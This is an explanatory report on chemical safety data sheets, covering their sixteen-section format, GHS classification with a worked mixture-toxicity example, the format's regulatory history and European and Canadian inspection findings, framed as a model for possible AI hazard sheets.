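# Chemical safety data sheets as a model for AI hazard sheets, and how well workers understand them

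## What a safety data sheet is and how one is written

A safety data sheet (SDS) is a document that the supplier of a hazardous chemical must give to its business customers. Its sixteen sections follow a fixed order, from the product's name and hazards, through first aid, storage and protective equipment, to toxicology and transport. Employers must keep the sheet where their workers can consult it. In older rules and studies it is called a material safety data sheet (MSDS). AI systems have no standard equivalent, although developers publish some documentation and some laws require it. Could AI systems come with a standard sheet, and would the people who work with them understand it?

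Besides the sixteen headings, the chemical scheme includes published criteria for assigning a fixed warning phrase based on laboratory data, and legal duties to pass that phrase from the manufacturer to the person handling the container. An AI version would need some counterpart to both the criteria and the duties.

In AI, a model is the trained component, and a system is the product built on it, including its instructions, tools and interface. The provider develops or supplies the model or system, and the deployer, often an employer, is the organisation that uses it. Providers describe their products in model cards and system cards, which cover intended uses, test results and known limits. An AI hazard sheet, by contrast, is hypothetical. It would be a mandatory document in a fixed format that sets out a system's hazards and the precautions for those who work with it.

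Chemical sheets follow the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), a set of model rules from the United Nations for classifying chemicals by hazard and for writing their labels and data sheets. The rules are binding only in countries that adopt them. A 2023 international framework on chemicals set a target for every government to do so by 2030, according to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC, 2025). The American counterpart is the Hazard Communication Standard, a workplace rule dating from 1983. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, has since rewritten it to match the GHS, and the current text, OSHA's *Hazard communication*, follows mainly the seventh edition. The UN released the eleventh edition in September 2025, according to ChemRadar's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025). García Couto's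 *Introduction to the GHS Sub-Committee Work, Updates (in General) and Latest Updates* (2025) lists the main changes, including a new hazard category for chemicals that contribute to global warming. Her list includes no change to the limits for acute toxicity or to the sixteen-section format.

### Hazard, risk and hazard communication

Hazard is the capacity to cause harm, while risk is how likely and how severe the harm is in a given use. Drain cleaner is equally hazardous in a locked cupboard and in an open bucket on a nursery floor, but the risk is much higher in the bucket. Chemical classification is based on hazard, so the classifier considers the substance's intrinsic properties and not how much of it any particular worker will breathe in or touch.

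The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (tenth edition, 2023) explains that it relies on information because there are too many chemicals for any authority to regulate one by one. Users learn what a chemical is and what it can do, then take the protective measures that suit their workplace. It is reasonable to divide the work this way between the supplier, who knows the chemical, and the employer, who knows the workplace.

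Data sheets do take some account of how a chemical is used, though. The US rule now requires suppliers to cover hazards that arise when a chemical changes its physical form, and the hazards of reaction products in known or reasonably anticipated uses. Suppliers have to include the reaction products on the sheet but don't have to put them on the label. In the European Union, some data sheets have annexes, called exposure scenarios, that set out the conditions under which a given use is safe.

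Hazard communication consists of a label, a data sheet and training. The short label on the container gives the product's name, a signal word, hazard statements, pictograms, precautionary statements and the supplier's contact details. The data sheet gives more detail. Employers must train workers when they start in an area with hazardous chemicals, and again whenever a new hazard is introduced. The training must cover how to notice a leak, what the chemicals can do, how workers can protect themselves, and how to read the label and the sheet, including the order in which the information appears. OSHA therefore does not expect workers to understand a sheet without training, so a test of whether they understand data sheets also partly tests whether their employers trained them.

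### How a supplier classifies a chemical

Classification means assigning a product to a hazard class and category by comparing data with published criteria. In the United States, the manufacturer or importer is responsible for classification.

A supplier writing a safety data sheet must first consider the full range of available literature and other evidence on the chemical's potential hazards, which can include animal studies, laboratory tests on cells, accident records and epidemiology. Neither the US rule nor the GHS requires new testing, and the UN text lists a reduced need for testing among the benefits of harmonisation. A sheet can therefore be only as informative as the studies already run for other reasons.

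The classifier then compares the data with the criteria. The United Nations text has seventeen chapters of criteria for physical hazards (explosives, flammable liquids and so on), ten for health hazards and two for environmental ones. Some criteria are numerical thresholds. For the many that are not, OSHA's appendix on health hazards calls for expert judgement on the total weight of evidence, so two careful classifiers could disagree about the same file. Under the appendix's guidance, reliable human data generally take precedence, but a well-conducted animal study still counts if no human cases have turned up, and a single sound positive study may be enough to classify. For skin corrosion, an absence of incidents is not in itself a reason to leave a chemical unclassified, because the amount of exposure is usually unknown.

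The result is a class and a category, such as acute oral toxicity, Category 3. Category 1 is the most severe. The numbers rank severity only within a class, so a Category 2 flammable liquid is not necessarily as dangerous as a Category 2 poison. If the evidence shows a harmful effect that fits none of the classes, the effect falls under "hazard not otherwise classified" in the US rule, and the supplier must describe it on the sheet.

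Once a chemical is classified, the supplier has little freedom. For each hazard class and category, tables in the rule give the signal word, which is "Danger" for more severe hazards and "Warning" for less severe ones. They also give a hazard statement, which is a fixed phrase such as "Toxic if swallowed", a set of precautionary statements and, in most cases, a pictogram, which is one of eight black symbols in a red diamond. The supplier can leave out a precaution if it can show that the precaution is inappropriate. It can also add detail, as long as this doesn't contradict the standard wording or cast doubt on it.

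### A worked example: a poisonous mixture

Acute oral toxicity is a simple example of the procedure. The usual measure is the LD50, the single dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that kills half of the test animals, preferably rats. The supplier uses the LD50 as the acute toxicity estimate (ATE), or a substitute that the rule allows if no LD50 exists. A lower ATE means a more poisonous chemical.

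| Category | ATE (mg/kg) | Signal word | Hazard statement | Pictogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 5 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed | Skull and crossbones |
| 2 | above 5, up to 50 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed | Skull and crossbones |
| 3 | above 50, up to 300 | Danger | Toxic if swallowed | Skull and crossbones |
| 4 | above 300, up to 2,000 | Warning | Harmful if swallowed | Exclamation mark |
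| 5 (GHS only) | above 2,000, up to 5,000 | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed | None |

The US rule and the GHS share the first four categories, but OSHA has not adopted Category 5. A chemical with an LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg can therefore carry a warning about swallowing in one country and none in another, the kind of difference the UN's negotiators set out to remove.

Many workplace products are mixtures, and for these the supplier works down a sequence. If someone has tested the mixture as a whole, that result decides. If not, but good data exist on the ingredients and on a similar mixture, the supplier reasons from the similar one under set "bridging principles", which cover cases such as a diluted version of a tested product or another batch of it. Failing both, the supplier calculates from the ingredients:

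100 / ATEmix = C1/ATE1 + C2/ATE2 + …

Here each C is an ingredient's concentration in per cent, and each ATE is that ingredient's acute toxicity estimate. Ingredients that the supplier can presume harmless, such as water or sugar, drop out. Take a cleaning fluid that contains 10% of an ingredient at 100 mg/kg, 20% of another at 1,000 mg/kg, and water. The right-hand side is 10/100 + 20/1,000 = 0.12, and 100 divided by 0.12 is about 833 mg/kg. That lies between 300 and 2,000, so the fluid belongs in Category 4. It gets "Warning", "Harmful if swallowed" and the exclamation mark. The precautions tell the user to wash after handling the fluid and not to eat, drink or smoke while using it. Anyone who swallows it should rinse their mouth, and call a poison centre or doctor if they feel unwell. (The 2025 edition of the GHS changed some of the statements about treatment and medical help, as García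 Couto noted, so the medical advice may read differently in countries that adopt it.)

Because the categories have sharp cutoffs, a very small change in a mixture can change its label considerably. The first ingredient on its own is a Category 3 poison with a skull and crossbones on its label, but the fluid carries a milder warning because the ingredient is diluted to 10%. At 31%, the estimate would be 303 mg/kg and the label would still read "Warning". At 32%, the estimate would be 294 mg/kg and the label would change to "Danger" and "Toxic if swallowed", with the skull and crossbones.

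A supplier may also lack the LD50s and know only each ingredient's category. The supplier then uses the point value the rule sets for each category, which is 100 mg/kg for Category 3 and 500 mg/kg for Category 4. This rougher method gives an estimate of 714 mg/kg for the original fluid instead of 833, but the fluid's category stays the same.

If ingredients of unknown toxicity make up no more than 10% of the mixture, the supplier uses the formula as it stands, which amounts to counting them as water. Above 10%, the supplier replaces the 100 on the left-hand side with 100 minus the unknown percentage. If the other 70% of the cleaning fluid were unstudied ingredients instead of water, the estimate would be 30 divided by 0.12, or 250 mg/kg, and the fluid would move up to Category 3. Missing data can therefore strengthen the warning for a mixture, although a pure substance that nobody has studied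 may get no category at all. Whenever an untested mixture contains 1% or more of an ingredient of unknown acute toxicity, the label and the sheet must also give the percentage whose acute toxicity is unknown.

### The sixteen sections

Once the classification is settled, the supplier fills in the sheet. The US rule prescribes these headings and their order, and an appendix sets the minimum content.

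| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Product name as on the label, recommended uses and restrictions, supplier's address, emergency telephone number |
| 2. Hazard identification | Classification, signal word, hazard statements, symbols, precautions |
| 3. Composition | Names, registry numbers and concentrations of the hazardous ingredients |
| 4. First-aid measures | What to do after inhalation, swallowing, or skin or eye contact; main symptoms; when medical care is urgent |
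| 5. Fire-fighting measures | Extinguishers that work and those that do not, dangerous fumes, equipment for fire crews |
| 6. Accidental release measures | How to contain and clean up a spill, and what to wear |
| 7. Handling and storage | Safe handling, storage conditions, what to keep the product away from |
| 8. Exposure controls and personal protection | Workplace exposure limits, ventilation, gloves, goggles, respirators |
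| 9. Physical and chemical properties | Colour, odour, boiling point, flash point, pH and similar data |
| 10. Stability and reactivity | Dangerous reactions, conditions and materials to avoid |
| 11. Toxicological information | Health effects, immediate and delayed; toxicity figures; listings as a carcinogen |
| 12. Ecological information | Effects on wildlife, persistence, build-up in organisms |
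| 13. Disposal considerations | Safe handling of waste and contaminated packaging |
| 14. Transport information | UN number, transport hazard class, packing group |
| 15. Regulatory information | Other safety, health and environmental rules for the product |
| 16. Other information | Date of preparation or last revision |

OSHA does not enforce the contents of sections 12 to 15, which lie outside its jurisdiction. A supplier that finds no relevant information for a subheading must say so there instead of leaving it blank.

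For the cleaning fluid, "Harmful if swallowed" goes into section 2, the two toxic ingredients into section 3, the advice to rinse the mouth into section 4, and the toxicity figures into section 11. The supplier can take nearly all of section 2 from the tables but has to write much of the rest, because the rule specifies what each section must cover without setting the wording or the order of points within it. Two suppliers of the same fluid should therefore print the same hazard statement, but may well give different advice on gloves.

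### Who writes, passes on, keeps and updates the sheet

The manufacturer or importer must write or obtain a sheet for every hazardous chemical it produces or imports. It must send the sheet to distributors and employers no later than the first shipment, send the new version with the first shipment after any update, and supply the sheet on request. Distributors have the same duty to their own customers, though the rules are somewhat looser for retail shops. Employers must keep a sheet for each hazardous chemical in use and make it readily accessible to workers during every shift. They may keep the sheets on a computer instead of on paper if workers can still get to them immediately. The sheet must be in English, but employers may keep translations as well.

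Employers may rely on the supplier's classification without checking it. A company that blends a product may likewise rely on the sheets of its ingredients, unless it knows, or with reasonable diligence should know, that a sheet is wrong or incomplete. A small paint maker therefore doesn't have to do its own toxicology, but a mistake in one sheet can pass into many others, and inspectors do find mistakes. Since the 2024 revision of the US rule, corrections have to pass from sheet to sheet in the same way. *OSHA Labels and Safety Data Sheets* (2026), an August alert to businesses, urged downstream users to start reviewing their ingredients' incoming sheets and updating their own.

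A supplier that learns of significant new information about a hazard, or about ways to protect against it, must add it to the sheet within three months. It has six months to revise the label if the new information is about a hazard. The supplier sends the revised sheet with the next shipment, so a customer who never reorders isn't automatically notified and has to ask for the update.

The 2024 revision is reaching workplaces in stages. In a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, OSHA moved every deadline back by four months because its own guidance was not ready. Suppliers of single substances had until 19 May 2026, and employers had until 20 November 2026 to make necessary changes to workplace labels, written programmes and training for those substances. Bergeson (2026) was still reminding employers of their deadline that November, in *Revised HCS November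 20, 2026, Deadline for Employers Is Fast Approaching*. For mixtures, the deadlines are 19 November 2027 for suppliers and 19 May 2028 for employers, and until then businesses may follow the old version of the rule, the new one or both. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *HazCom 2024 Readiness* (2026), only about one in five sheets in workplace libraries is a version from after the rule change. Given the later deadlines for mixtures, this figure measures how slowly revisions reach employers and is not a count of violations.

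The US rule does not apply to radiation or biological hazards, or to consumer products that workers use as intended and no more heavily than a consumer would. It also does not cover office workers who encounter hazardous chemicals only in isolated, non-routine instances.

### What a supplier may withhold

The GHS leaves the protection of business secrets largely to each country. In the United States, OSHA lets a supplier leave an ingredient's specific identity and exact concentration out of section 3 if the supplier can support the claim that they are trade secrets. The sheet must say that information has been withheld, and it must still disclose the ingredient's hazards, properties and effects.

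A supplier that withholds a concentration must also print a range in its place. The rule prescribes thirteen ranges, from "0.1% to 1%" up to "80% to 100%", and the supplier must use the narrowest one that fits. The second ingredient of the cleaning fluid is present at 20%, so the sheet would give 10% to 30%.

A supplier must immediately disclose information withheld as a trade secret if a treating physician or other licensed health professional decides that there is a medical emergency and that treatment requires the information. The supplier can ask for paperwork only afterwards. Without an emergency, exposed workers, their representatives (including unions) and the health professionals who serve them can still obtain the information. They have to ask in writing, name an occupational health need such as choosing protective equipment or measuring exposure, explain why information on the chemical's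 effects and controls would not be enough, and sign a confidentiality agreement. A supplier that refuses must give its reasons and evidence in writing within thirty days. The person who asked can take the refusal to OSHA, which can cite the supplier if the trade secret claim is not genuine or if the health need is genuine.

OSHA can demand any information that the rule requires a supplier to disclose, even if it is a trade secret. But if a company's process for making a chemical is a trade secret, these provisions do not require the company to reveal it to anyone.

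## How the sixteen-section format was designed

The fixed order of headings began as a voluntary industry standard. The trade association that sponsored it had opposed any fixed format until users of the sheets complained.

### Early sheets

Nineteenth-century chemists wrote down safety precautions for their customers, according to JRM Lab's *Brief History of the MSDS* (1997). The modern data sheet came out of the chemical industry in the 1940s and 1950s, according to OSHA's review of its own rule, *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004). Miller (2020) writes in *Factors Affecting Comprehensibility of the Globally Harmonized System of Chemicals* that companies designed those first sheets for safety professionals rather than ordinary employees. Diebol, Matys and Wilson (2022) trace the legal requirements to Department of Labor shipyard regulations of the 1960s, which passed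 to OSHA in 1971.

Outside the shipyards, many employers did not know what they were using. *Improving Workplace Hazard Communication* (Elena Fagotto and Archon Fung, Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) describes a 1972 survey by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body for workplace safety. For 90% of the chemicals in the workplaces surveyed, neither the employer nor the employee knew what the trade-name products contained. A worker who fell ill could often tell a doctor little more than "I work with the 203 stock".

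### The 1983 rule: required content, free format

OSHA spent nine years on a rule for informing workers about chemical hazards. In January 1981 it proposed that employers put extensive hazard information on every container in the workplace, including pipes, but it withdrew the proposal within a month. It proposed a new version in 1982 and held nineteen days of hearings in four cities. The final rule of November 1983 listed what a data sheet had to contain, including the chemical's identity, properties, health effects, exposure limits, precautions and first aid, but it didn't specify headings or an order.

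OSHA explained that it wanted companies with effective voluntary programmes to be able to keep them without substantially changing them. Manufacturers had testified that they had developed their own sheet formats over the years, and they did not want to give these up. This is according to the *Report of the Hazard Communication Workgroup* (1996) by NACOSH, a federal committee that advises OSHA.

NIOSH and OSHA disagreed over the same question for labels. NIOSH wanted one fixed format, arguing that workers who see many layouts take in less. OSHA left the existing formats in place, replying that nothing in the record showed one labelling system to be inherently more effective than another, so it had no grounds for disrupting current practice. It also acknowledged that the rule as a whole rested mainly on the experience and policy views of the people who testified, not on scientific studies.

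The same hearings determined how much information the sheet had to contain. Unions wanted the chemical name of every ingredient on the label, arguing that many workers would be too afraid of retaliation to ask for a data sheet and would only ever see the label. OSHA instead put the names on the sheet, which workers could read or copy without taking a label off a drum, and gave workers a legal right of access to it. Daniel Felker, a behavioural scientist on the oil industry's panel, had told OSHA that each extra message on a label weakens the others. Daniel Teitelbaum, a consultant, said pesticide labels held a vast amount of information "which absolutely nobody understands". OSHA therefore kept the label short and put the remaining information on the sheet, whose length it did not limit.

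### How the industry settled an order

In 1985 OSHA offered an optional two-page form, Form 174, to manufacturers who wanted guidance. A 1986 law gave data sheets to fire departments and local emergency planners, and in 1987 OSHA extended its rule from manufacturing to every industry with exposed workers. These new readers had to find information in sheets from many suppliers, each with its own layout. When OSHA asked the public in 1990 how to improve labels and sheets, it received about 600 replies, and the vast majority favoured a standard format. According to NACOSH, the main reason was that readers wanted to know that a given piece of information would always be in the same place.

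By then, criticism from users had led the Chemical Manufacturers Association to set up a committee on the problem. The committee met employers, workers, health professionals and emergency responders and asked what they needed from a sheet. Its guidelines became ANSI Z400.1, a voluntary standard that the American National Standards Institute issued in 1993. The table lists the standard's subjects in order, with the readers it assigned to each and each subject's place in the GHS.

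| Subject | ANSI 1993 | GHS | Main readers under the ANSI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and supplier | 1 | 1 | All users |
| Ingredients | 2 | 3 | All users |
| Hazards | 3 | 2 | Emergency crews (overview); everyone (health effects) |
| First aid | 4 | 4 | People without medical training; doctors (separate notes) |
| Fire-fighting | 5 | 5 | Employees, emergency crews, safety professionals |
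| Spills and leaks | 6 | 6 | Emergency crews, environmental professionals |
| Handling and storage | 7 | 7 | Employees, employers, safety professionals |
| Exposure limits and protective equipment | 8 | 8 | Employees, employers, safety professionals, emergency crews |
| Physical and chemical properties | 9 | 9 | All users |
| Stability and reactivity | 10 | 10 | Employees, safety professionals |
| Toxicology | 11 | 11 | Medical and safety professionals, toxicologists |
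| Ecology | 12 | 12 | Environmental professionals |
| Disposal | 13 | 13 | Environmental professionals, waste managers |
| Transport | 14 | 14 | Shippers, emergency crews |
| Regulation | 15 | 15 | Compliance staff |
| Other information | 16 | 16 | All users |

The committee concluded that emergency responders and the employees who handle the material had the most critical needs. Both had to know what the substance was, what it could do, how to give first aid and what to do in a fire. The first five sections cover these points. Under the standard, suppliers were also to write each section in language that suited its readers and to include a short emergency overview in plain words.

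The order of the sections is more useful in an accident than during routine work. A worker needs to know about gloves and goggles before opening the container, but protective equipment is in section 8, after the sections on fires and spills. Robert Murray of Coors Ceramics asked the advisory committee to list the equipment at the top of the sheet, just under the hazard ratings. The GHS sheet partly addresses his concern, since the precautionary statements in section 2 can include an instruction to wear gloves.

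The consultation provided limited evidence that workers would understand the new layout. It could establish what people wanted to find, but not whether they would find or understand it. The accounts from NACOSH and OSHA describe meetings with users but no trial of the section order on workers. The experiment that compared formats came after the standard.

### The advisory committee and the short worker sheet

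Complaints continued, and in September 1995 OSHA asked NACOSH how to simplify the sheets, cut paperwork, improve training and focus enforcement on serious hazards. A workgroup of fourteen people from unions, large and small companies, state governments and consultancies heard four days of public testimony that autumn and winter. Almost all the witnesses wanted a standard format, and most favoured the ANSI one. The workgroup recommended that OSHA endorse the ANSI headings and their order without changing its rule.

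The workgroup also considered the only study it had of how well the sheets were understood, a small one from 1991. The sheets' formats varied so much that the researchers could not control for them, and the workgroup took this as support for a standard format. The support is weak, because the study could not isolate the effect of format and so could not show that a standard one helps.

Many witnesses, mainly from small businesses, wanted a much shorter sheet of one or two pages with only what an employee needed to know. The American Dental Association had already drafted a two-page version for its members' suppliers. John Burger, who said he had written more than 8,000 data sheets, proposed a one-page summary for employees and a separate ANSI-style sheet for specialists. The American Trucking Associations suggested a similar two-part division.

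NACOSH gave several reasons for not recommending a short sheet:

- A short sheet could not replace the long one, so suppliers would have to produce an additional document, and few witnesses wanted that.
- The dentists' version had no sections on toxicology, disposal or spills, and no room for mixtures. Other trades would want other omissions, and suppliers could not write a different sheet for each.
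- The opening sections of the ANSI sheet were supposed to do the same job.

OSHA still held this position in its 2004 review. It added that the label already gives workers a simple summary and that training explains the rest, so a second sheet would duplicate both and double the paperwork for each chemical.

These arguments are mostly about cost and duplication, and do not show that a worker learns as much from a label and the front of a long sheet as from a page written for workers. In the same review, OSHA conceded that no data sheet could realistically give every audience all the information it needed and be comprehensible to all of them. The agency accepted that weakness so that it could have a single document, and relied on labels and training to make up for it.

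International Chemical Safety Cards were close to a short sheet. These peer-reviewed summaries covered more than 1,300 substances in fourteen languages by 2004. The workgroup considered them useful in some situations but noted that they lacked much of the information in a full sheet. They also describe substances, while most products on the market are mixtures, often unique to one manufacturer.

### Why the sheets grew long and numerous

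A typical sheet had two pages before the 1983 rule, and by 2004 most had at least four. NACOSH attributed the growth largely to the number of audiences. Toxicologists, doctors, fire crews, transport staff and environmental regulators all used the same document, and the material for them made the employee's part harder to find. Some witnesses wanted OSHA to move the technical sections into a separate document that suppliers would send only on request. The workgroup preferred to keep one sheet. Four of its sections (ecology, disposal, transport and regulation) covered matters under other agencies' authority, but a separate document for each agency would have increased the amount of paper, which the government had asked to reduce.

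Fear of lawsuits also made the sheets longer. In the United States, a supplier may be sued for failing to warn of a hazard, and OSHA noted in 2004 that this affects how long and complicated the sheets are.

The paperwork problem arose because manufacturers were sending out sheets for products that the rule did not cover, such as floor mats and light bulbs. They did this because customers demanded the sheets or because they feared liability. Small firms could not tell which sheets they had to keep, so they kept them all. One group of wholesalers told the workgroup that it had compiled a catalogue of more than 4,500 sheets and distributed over 160,000 copies, at a cost of more than a million dollars. It had included every sheet it received, whether or not the product was hazardous. In an emergency, a worker might have to search through scores of obsolete sheets to find the right one.

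As a remedy, the workgroup proposed that the first page state that the product was hazardous under OSHA's rule and give the type of hazard. This would have cost suppliers very little, but they could have kept sending the unnecessary sheets.

### Symbols before validation

The workgroup was more cautious about symbols than about headings, because some symbols had done poorly in tests. In a 1982 study for NIOSH, the National Bureau of Standards found that several widely used symbols performed badly, including some that the Department of Transportation required. A 1986 study for the Chemical Manufacturers Association tested symbols for eight hazards, such as toxicity, corrosion and flammability, and found that they conveyed only four.

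NACOSH therefore advised OSHA not to mandate symbols on its own until they had been validated, and urged the United States to insist on validation before any international system adopted them. It also recommended that employers be required to teach the symbols' meaning if they became compulsory. The workgroup endorsed the sixteen headings based on testimony, without requiring that they be validated first.

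Training seems to matter a great deal. In a 1997 literature review for OSHA, Barbara Sattler and two colleagues found that telling people a symbol's meaning just once could greatly improve their understanding of it.

### From Rio to the Globally Harmonized System

At the request of the US Trade Representative, OSHA had promised in 1983 to pursue international harmonisation of the rules on chemical labels and data sheets. Exporters had to prepare different labels and sheets for different countries, and the same chemical could count as flammable under one set of rules but not another. In June 1992 the United Nations conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro called for a single system for classifying and labelling chemicals, with data sheets and "easily understandable symbols", by 2000 if feasible.

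Six international organisations, including the World Health Organization, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the OECD, coordinated the work, and OSHA chaired the group that managed it. An ILO working group handled hazard communication. In 1995 it wrote to about 270 institutions, asking for their rules and any studies of whether people understood labels and data sheets. A chart of ten countries in the resulting report shows that seven required or recommended standard headings for data sheets. The replies were unclear on this point for the other three.

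The ILO recommended a sixteen-section sheet in 1990. The European Union then adopted a similar one, the International Organization for Standardization followed, and Canada accepted the format under its own rules. NACOSH credited the chemical industry's international association with spreading the section order. The ILO made its recommendation three years before the American ANSI standard was published, so that standard cannot have been its source, but the industry guidelines behind the standard may have been. By 1996 the workgroup could call the sixteen-section sheet a de facto international standard.

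The GHS negotiators changed very little in the ANSI format, and Fagotto and Fung judged the new sheet "not significantly different" from the old. OSHA described the two sheets as the same except that two headings had changed places. The outline of the 1993 standard in NACOSH's report identifies them as ingredients, formerly second, and hazards, formerly third. Readers of the GHS sheet therefore see the product's hazards before its list of chemical names and registry numbers, which fits the ANSI committee's aim of putting the most urgent information first.

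### Standard phrases and the evidence behind them

The labels changed more than the sheets did. Under the 1983 rule, each supplier chose its own warning words, and the GHS replaced these with fixed phrases. OSHA said it wanted the change because workers were seeing different statements of the same hazard from different suppliers, and because small companies had to work out the wording themselves.

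These are good reasons for uniformity, but they do not show that workers understand the phrases the negotiators chose. Sattler and her colleagues, whose review for OSHA was meant to support the negotiations, called the literature on workplace labels, data sheets and training "surprisingly sparse". A professional society's list of published research on labels and data sheets included only one article on data sheets. Much of the research on labels studied college students rather than workers, and it often relied on people's opinions of a label or their guesses about what they would do.

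Most studies found that people took "Danger" to mean a more serious hazard than "Warning" or "Caution", but generally saw no difference between the last two. The GHS uses only "Danger" and "Warning", which is consistent with that result.

The official American position in the negotiations was that symbols and text warnings should be tested before the system included them. The catalogue entry for *Annexes 5 to 8* (2001), from the six organisations' joint programme (IOMC), records that a draft of October 2001 contained a method for testing comprehension. A UN committee formally adopted the GHS in December 2002, and the first edition appeared in 2003. The annex gave countries a way to test the labels and sheets, but having a method did not show that workers understood them. Fagotto and Fung were still urging OSHA to test whether workers understood the harmonised labels and sheets, and changed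 their behaviour, once the new formats were in use.

### Adoption in the United States

The prospect of a global system had delayed US reform. NACOSH had warned against a new rule that might be obsolete within a few years. McClure (2000) reported in *The headache of confusing chemical data sheets* that OSHA endorsed the committee's findings but put off action until there was a global agreement. OSHA later endorsed the ANSI format in its instructions to inspectors, but suppliers did not have to use it.

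The UN had hoped the GHS would be fully working by 2008. OSHA put it on its regulatory agenda in 2005 and issued its final rule in March 2012. The rule made the sheet's format compulsory, along with signal words, pictograms and fixed hazard statements (OSHA, 2012). The agency expected it to improve safety, make trade easier and save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Employers had to train workers on the new labels and sheets by December 2013, eighteen months before manufacturers had to finish converting them. The last deadline was in June 2016. OSHA's 2024 revision updated many details of the rule but kept the sixteen headings in the same order.

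## What inspections of the sheets show

Inspectors and researchers have found many faults in data sheets without asking workers to read them, by comparing the contents with the law and by measuring how difficult the language is. In official inspections, the share of faulty sheets ranges from 17% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from what the inspectors counted as a fault.

### The European inspections of 2023

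REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, sets suppliers' duties on data sheets. In 2023, inspectors in 28 countries checked over 2,500 sheets, mainly to see whether suppliers met requirements that had taken effect that January. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) published the results in December 2024. Two officials who worked on the project, Abdulqadir Mohamad Suleiman and Maciej Baranski, discussed the results on ECHA's *Safer Chemicals Podcast*.

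Inspectors found 35% of the sheets non-compliant. This figure covers missing, wrong or implausible information, and cases where the supplier provided no sheet. Suppliers had provided the sheet in 96% of the cases where they had to. Only 5% of the sheets were in the wrong language, and 13% lacked some of the elements and subsections that the new format requires. European suppliers must send a revised sheet to everyone who received the product in the previous twelve months, whereas American suppliers need only enclose it with the next shipment. In Europe, 19% of suppliers had no routine for sending revised sheets.

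In 27% of the sheets, inspectors considered some of the information incorrect or implausible. Baranski listed the most frequent problems by section.

| Section | Most frequent problems |
|---|---|
| 1. Identification | No formula identifier (a code that lets a poison centre look up the mixture); wrong uses |
| 2. Hazards | Incorrect or incomplete classification |
| 3. Composition | Newly required information missing; ingredients wrongly classified |
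| 8. Exposure controls | Too little or nothing on protective equipment; no workplace exposure limits |
| 9. Physical and chemical properties | Available data left out |

Some of these faults are much more serious than others. If the formula identifier is missing, a poison centre may take longer to find the product. A wrong classification in section 2 gives the worker the wrong signal word, hazard statement and precautions. According to ChemRadar's *ECHA Holds Webinar on SDS Inspection Findings* (2025), suppliers often failed to name the type of glove in section 8 or its breakthrough time, which is how long the material keeps the chemical out. Speakers at the webinar also warned that machine-translated sheets may omit critical hazards. Checking that a sheet is in the right language would not catch such an omission.

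Another 18% of the sheets lacked an exposure scenario where the law required one. Suppliers also often failed to meet the newest requirements. Of the sheets that had to cover nanoforms (very small particles of a substance), 67% did not cover them adequately, and nearly half of the sheets for hormone-disrupting products left out the information on that hazard.

Some omissions affect other companies' sheets. Suppliers had left the acute toxicity estimate out of section 3 in 35% of cases, according to the project's figures in *La centralità della SDS nella valutazione preliminare del rischio chimico* (2025), a set of slides by Ida Marcello of Italy's national health institute. A company that blends the ingredient into its own product then has to find the estimate elsewhere or use the rougher method of calculation.

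The project's inspectors mainly checked for completeness, going through each section to see that the required information was there and no field was empty. Quality was a secondary goal. Baranski said that non-compliance might be higher if one looked deeply into the content. A sheet with text in every field also passes the completeness check, however hard that text is to follow.

The inspections can't show what share of workers are at risk, although Suleiman concluded from the 35% that a third of workers may be unable to use the substances safely. The project counted sheets, and some products have far more users than others. A sheet could be non-compliant because it lacked a formula identifier or a cancer warning, but only the missing warning is likely to change what a worker does. Employers are also supposed to assess the risks themselves and train their staff, so some workers will have been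 protected despite a bad sheet.

### Whether the sheets are improving

Suleiman compared the 35% with two earlier results. About twenty years before, a project by CLEEN, a network of European enforcement authorities, had found 48% of sheets non-compliant. ECHA's second coordinated project, REF-2, reported 52% in 2012. He thought compliance was improving, mostly because of REACH's harmonised requirements and the industry's own efforts. But he said to take the comparison "with a pinch of salt", because the projects had looked at somewhat different things and the requirements had changed in between.

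There are other reasons to be cautious about comparing the 52% with the 35%. ECHA (2012) first announced the 52% as the share of inspected companies with non-compliant sheets, whereas the 35% is a share of sheets. This difference may not matter much, since ECHA's *Improvement of quality of SDS* (2019) put the defective share of REF-2's roughly 4,500 sheets at about half. ECHA's *Final report of the first coordinated REACH enforcement project* (2012), which covers inspections from 2009 to 2011, is harder to reconcile with the other results because it classed only 17% of sheets as deficient. If all four results measured the same thing, the sheets would have improved greatly, then become three times worse within a few years, and then partly recovered. It is much more likely that inspectors in different projects were looking for different faults.

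None of the projects was a random survey of the market. ECHA's *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018), on a later round of inspections, states that the number of inspections varied between countries and that the results don't necessarily represent the European market. Results also differ between countries. In the 2023 inspections, Italy's non-compliance rate for the main duty, supplying a sheet with the required content, was 50%, compared with 35% overall, according to Marcello. Italian suppliers may write worse sheets, but Italian inspectors may also have been stricter or have picked more doubtful products.

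There is better evidence that certain faults persist than there is for a trend. Baranski said inspectors kept finding the same problems as decades ago: wrong classifications, errors in composition and incomplete information on exposure controls. None of these problems comes from the new requirements. European suppliers have had to write sheets for mixtures since 1991, and he thought three decades should have been long enough to learn how.

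Researchers outside Europe had made similar complaints about the older sheets. In 2008, Nicol and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of the accuracy, comprehensibility and use of material safety data sheets. *Safety Data Sheets as a Hazard Communication Tool* (Ho and Tenkate, 2024) cites them among the critics who had found the sheets too technical, poorly organised, inaccurate and often incomplete. Canada required only nine headings on its sheets at the time. It now requires sixteen, but its inspectors still find many problems.

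### The Canadian audit and the problem of counting faults

Health Canada, the federal health department, audited 188 publicly available sheets to see how well suppliers were following the new format. It chose them to cover simple and complex products and a broad range of hazards. Godard (2018) presented the results to a professional society for chemical hazard communication. The reviewers recorded 4,967 breaches, an average of 26.4 per sheet. No sheet fully complied, and the number of breaches per sheet ranged from two to 70.

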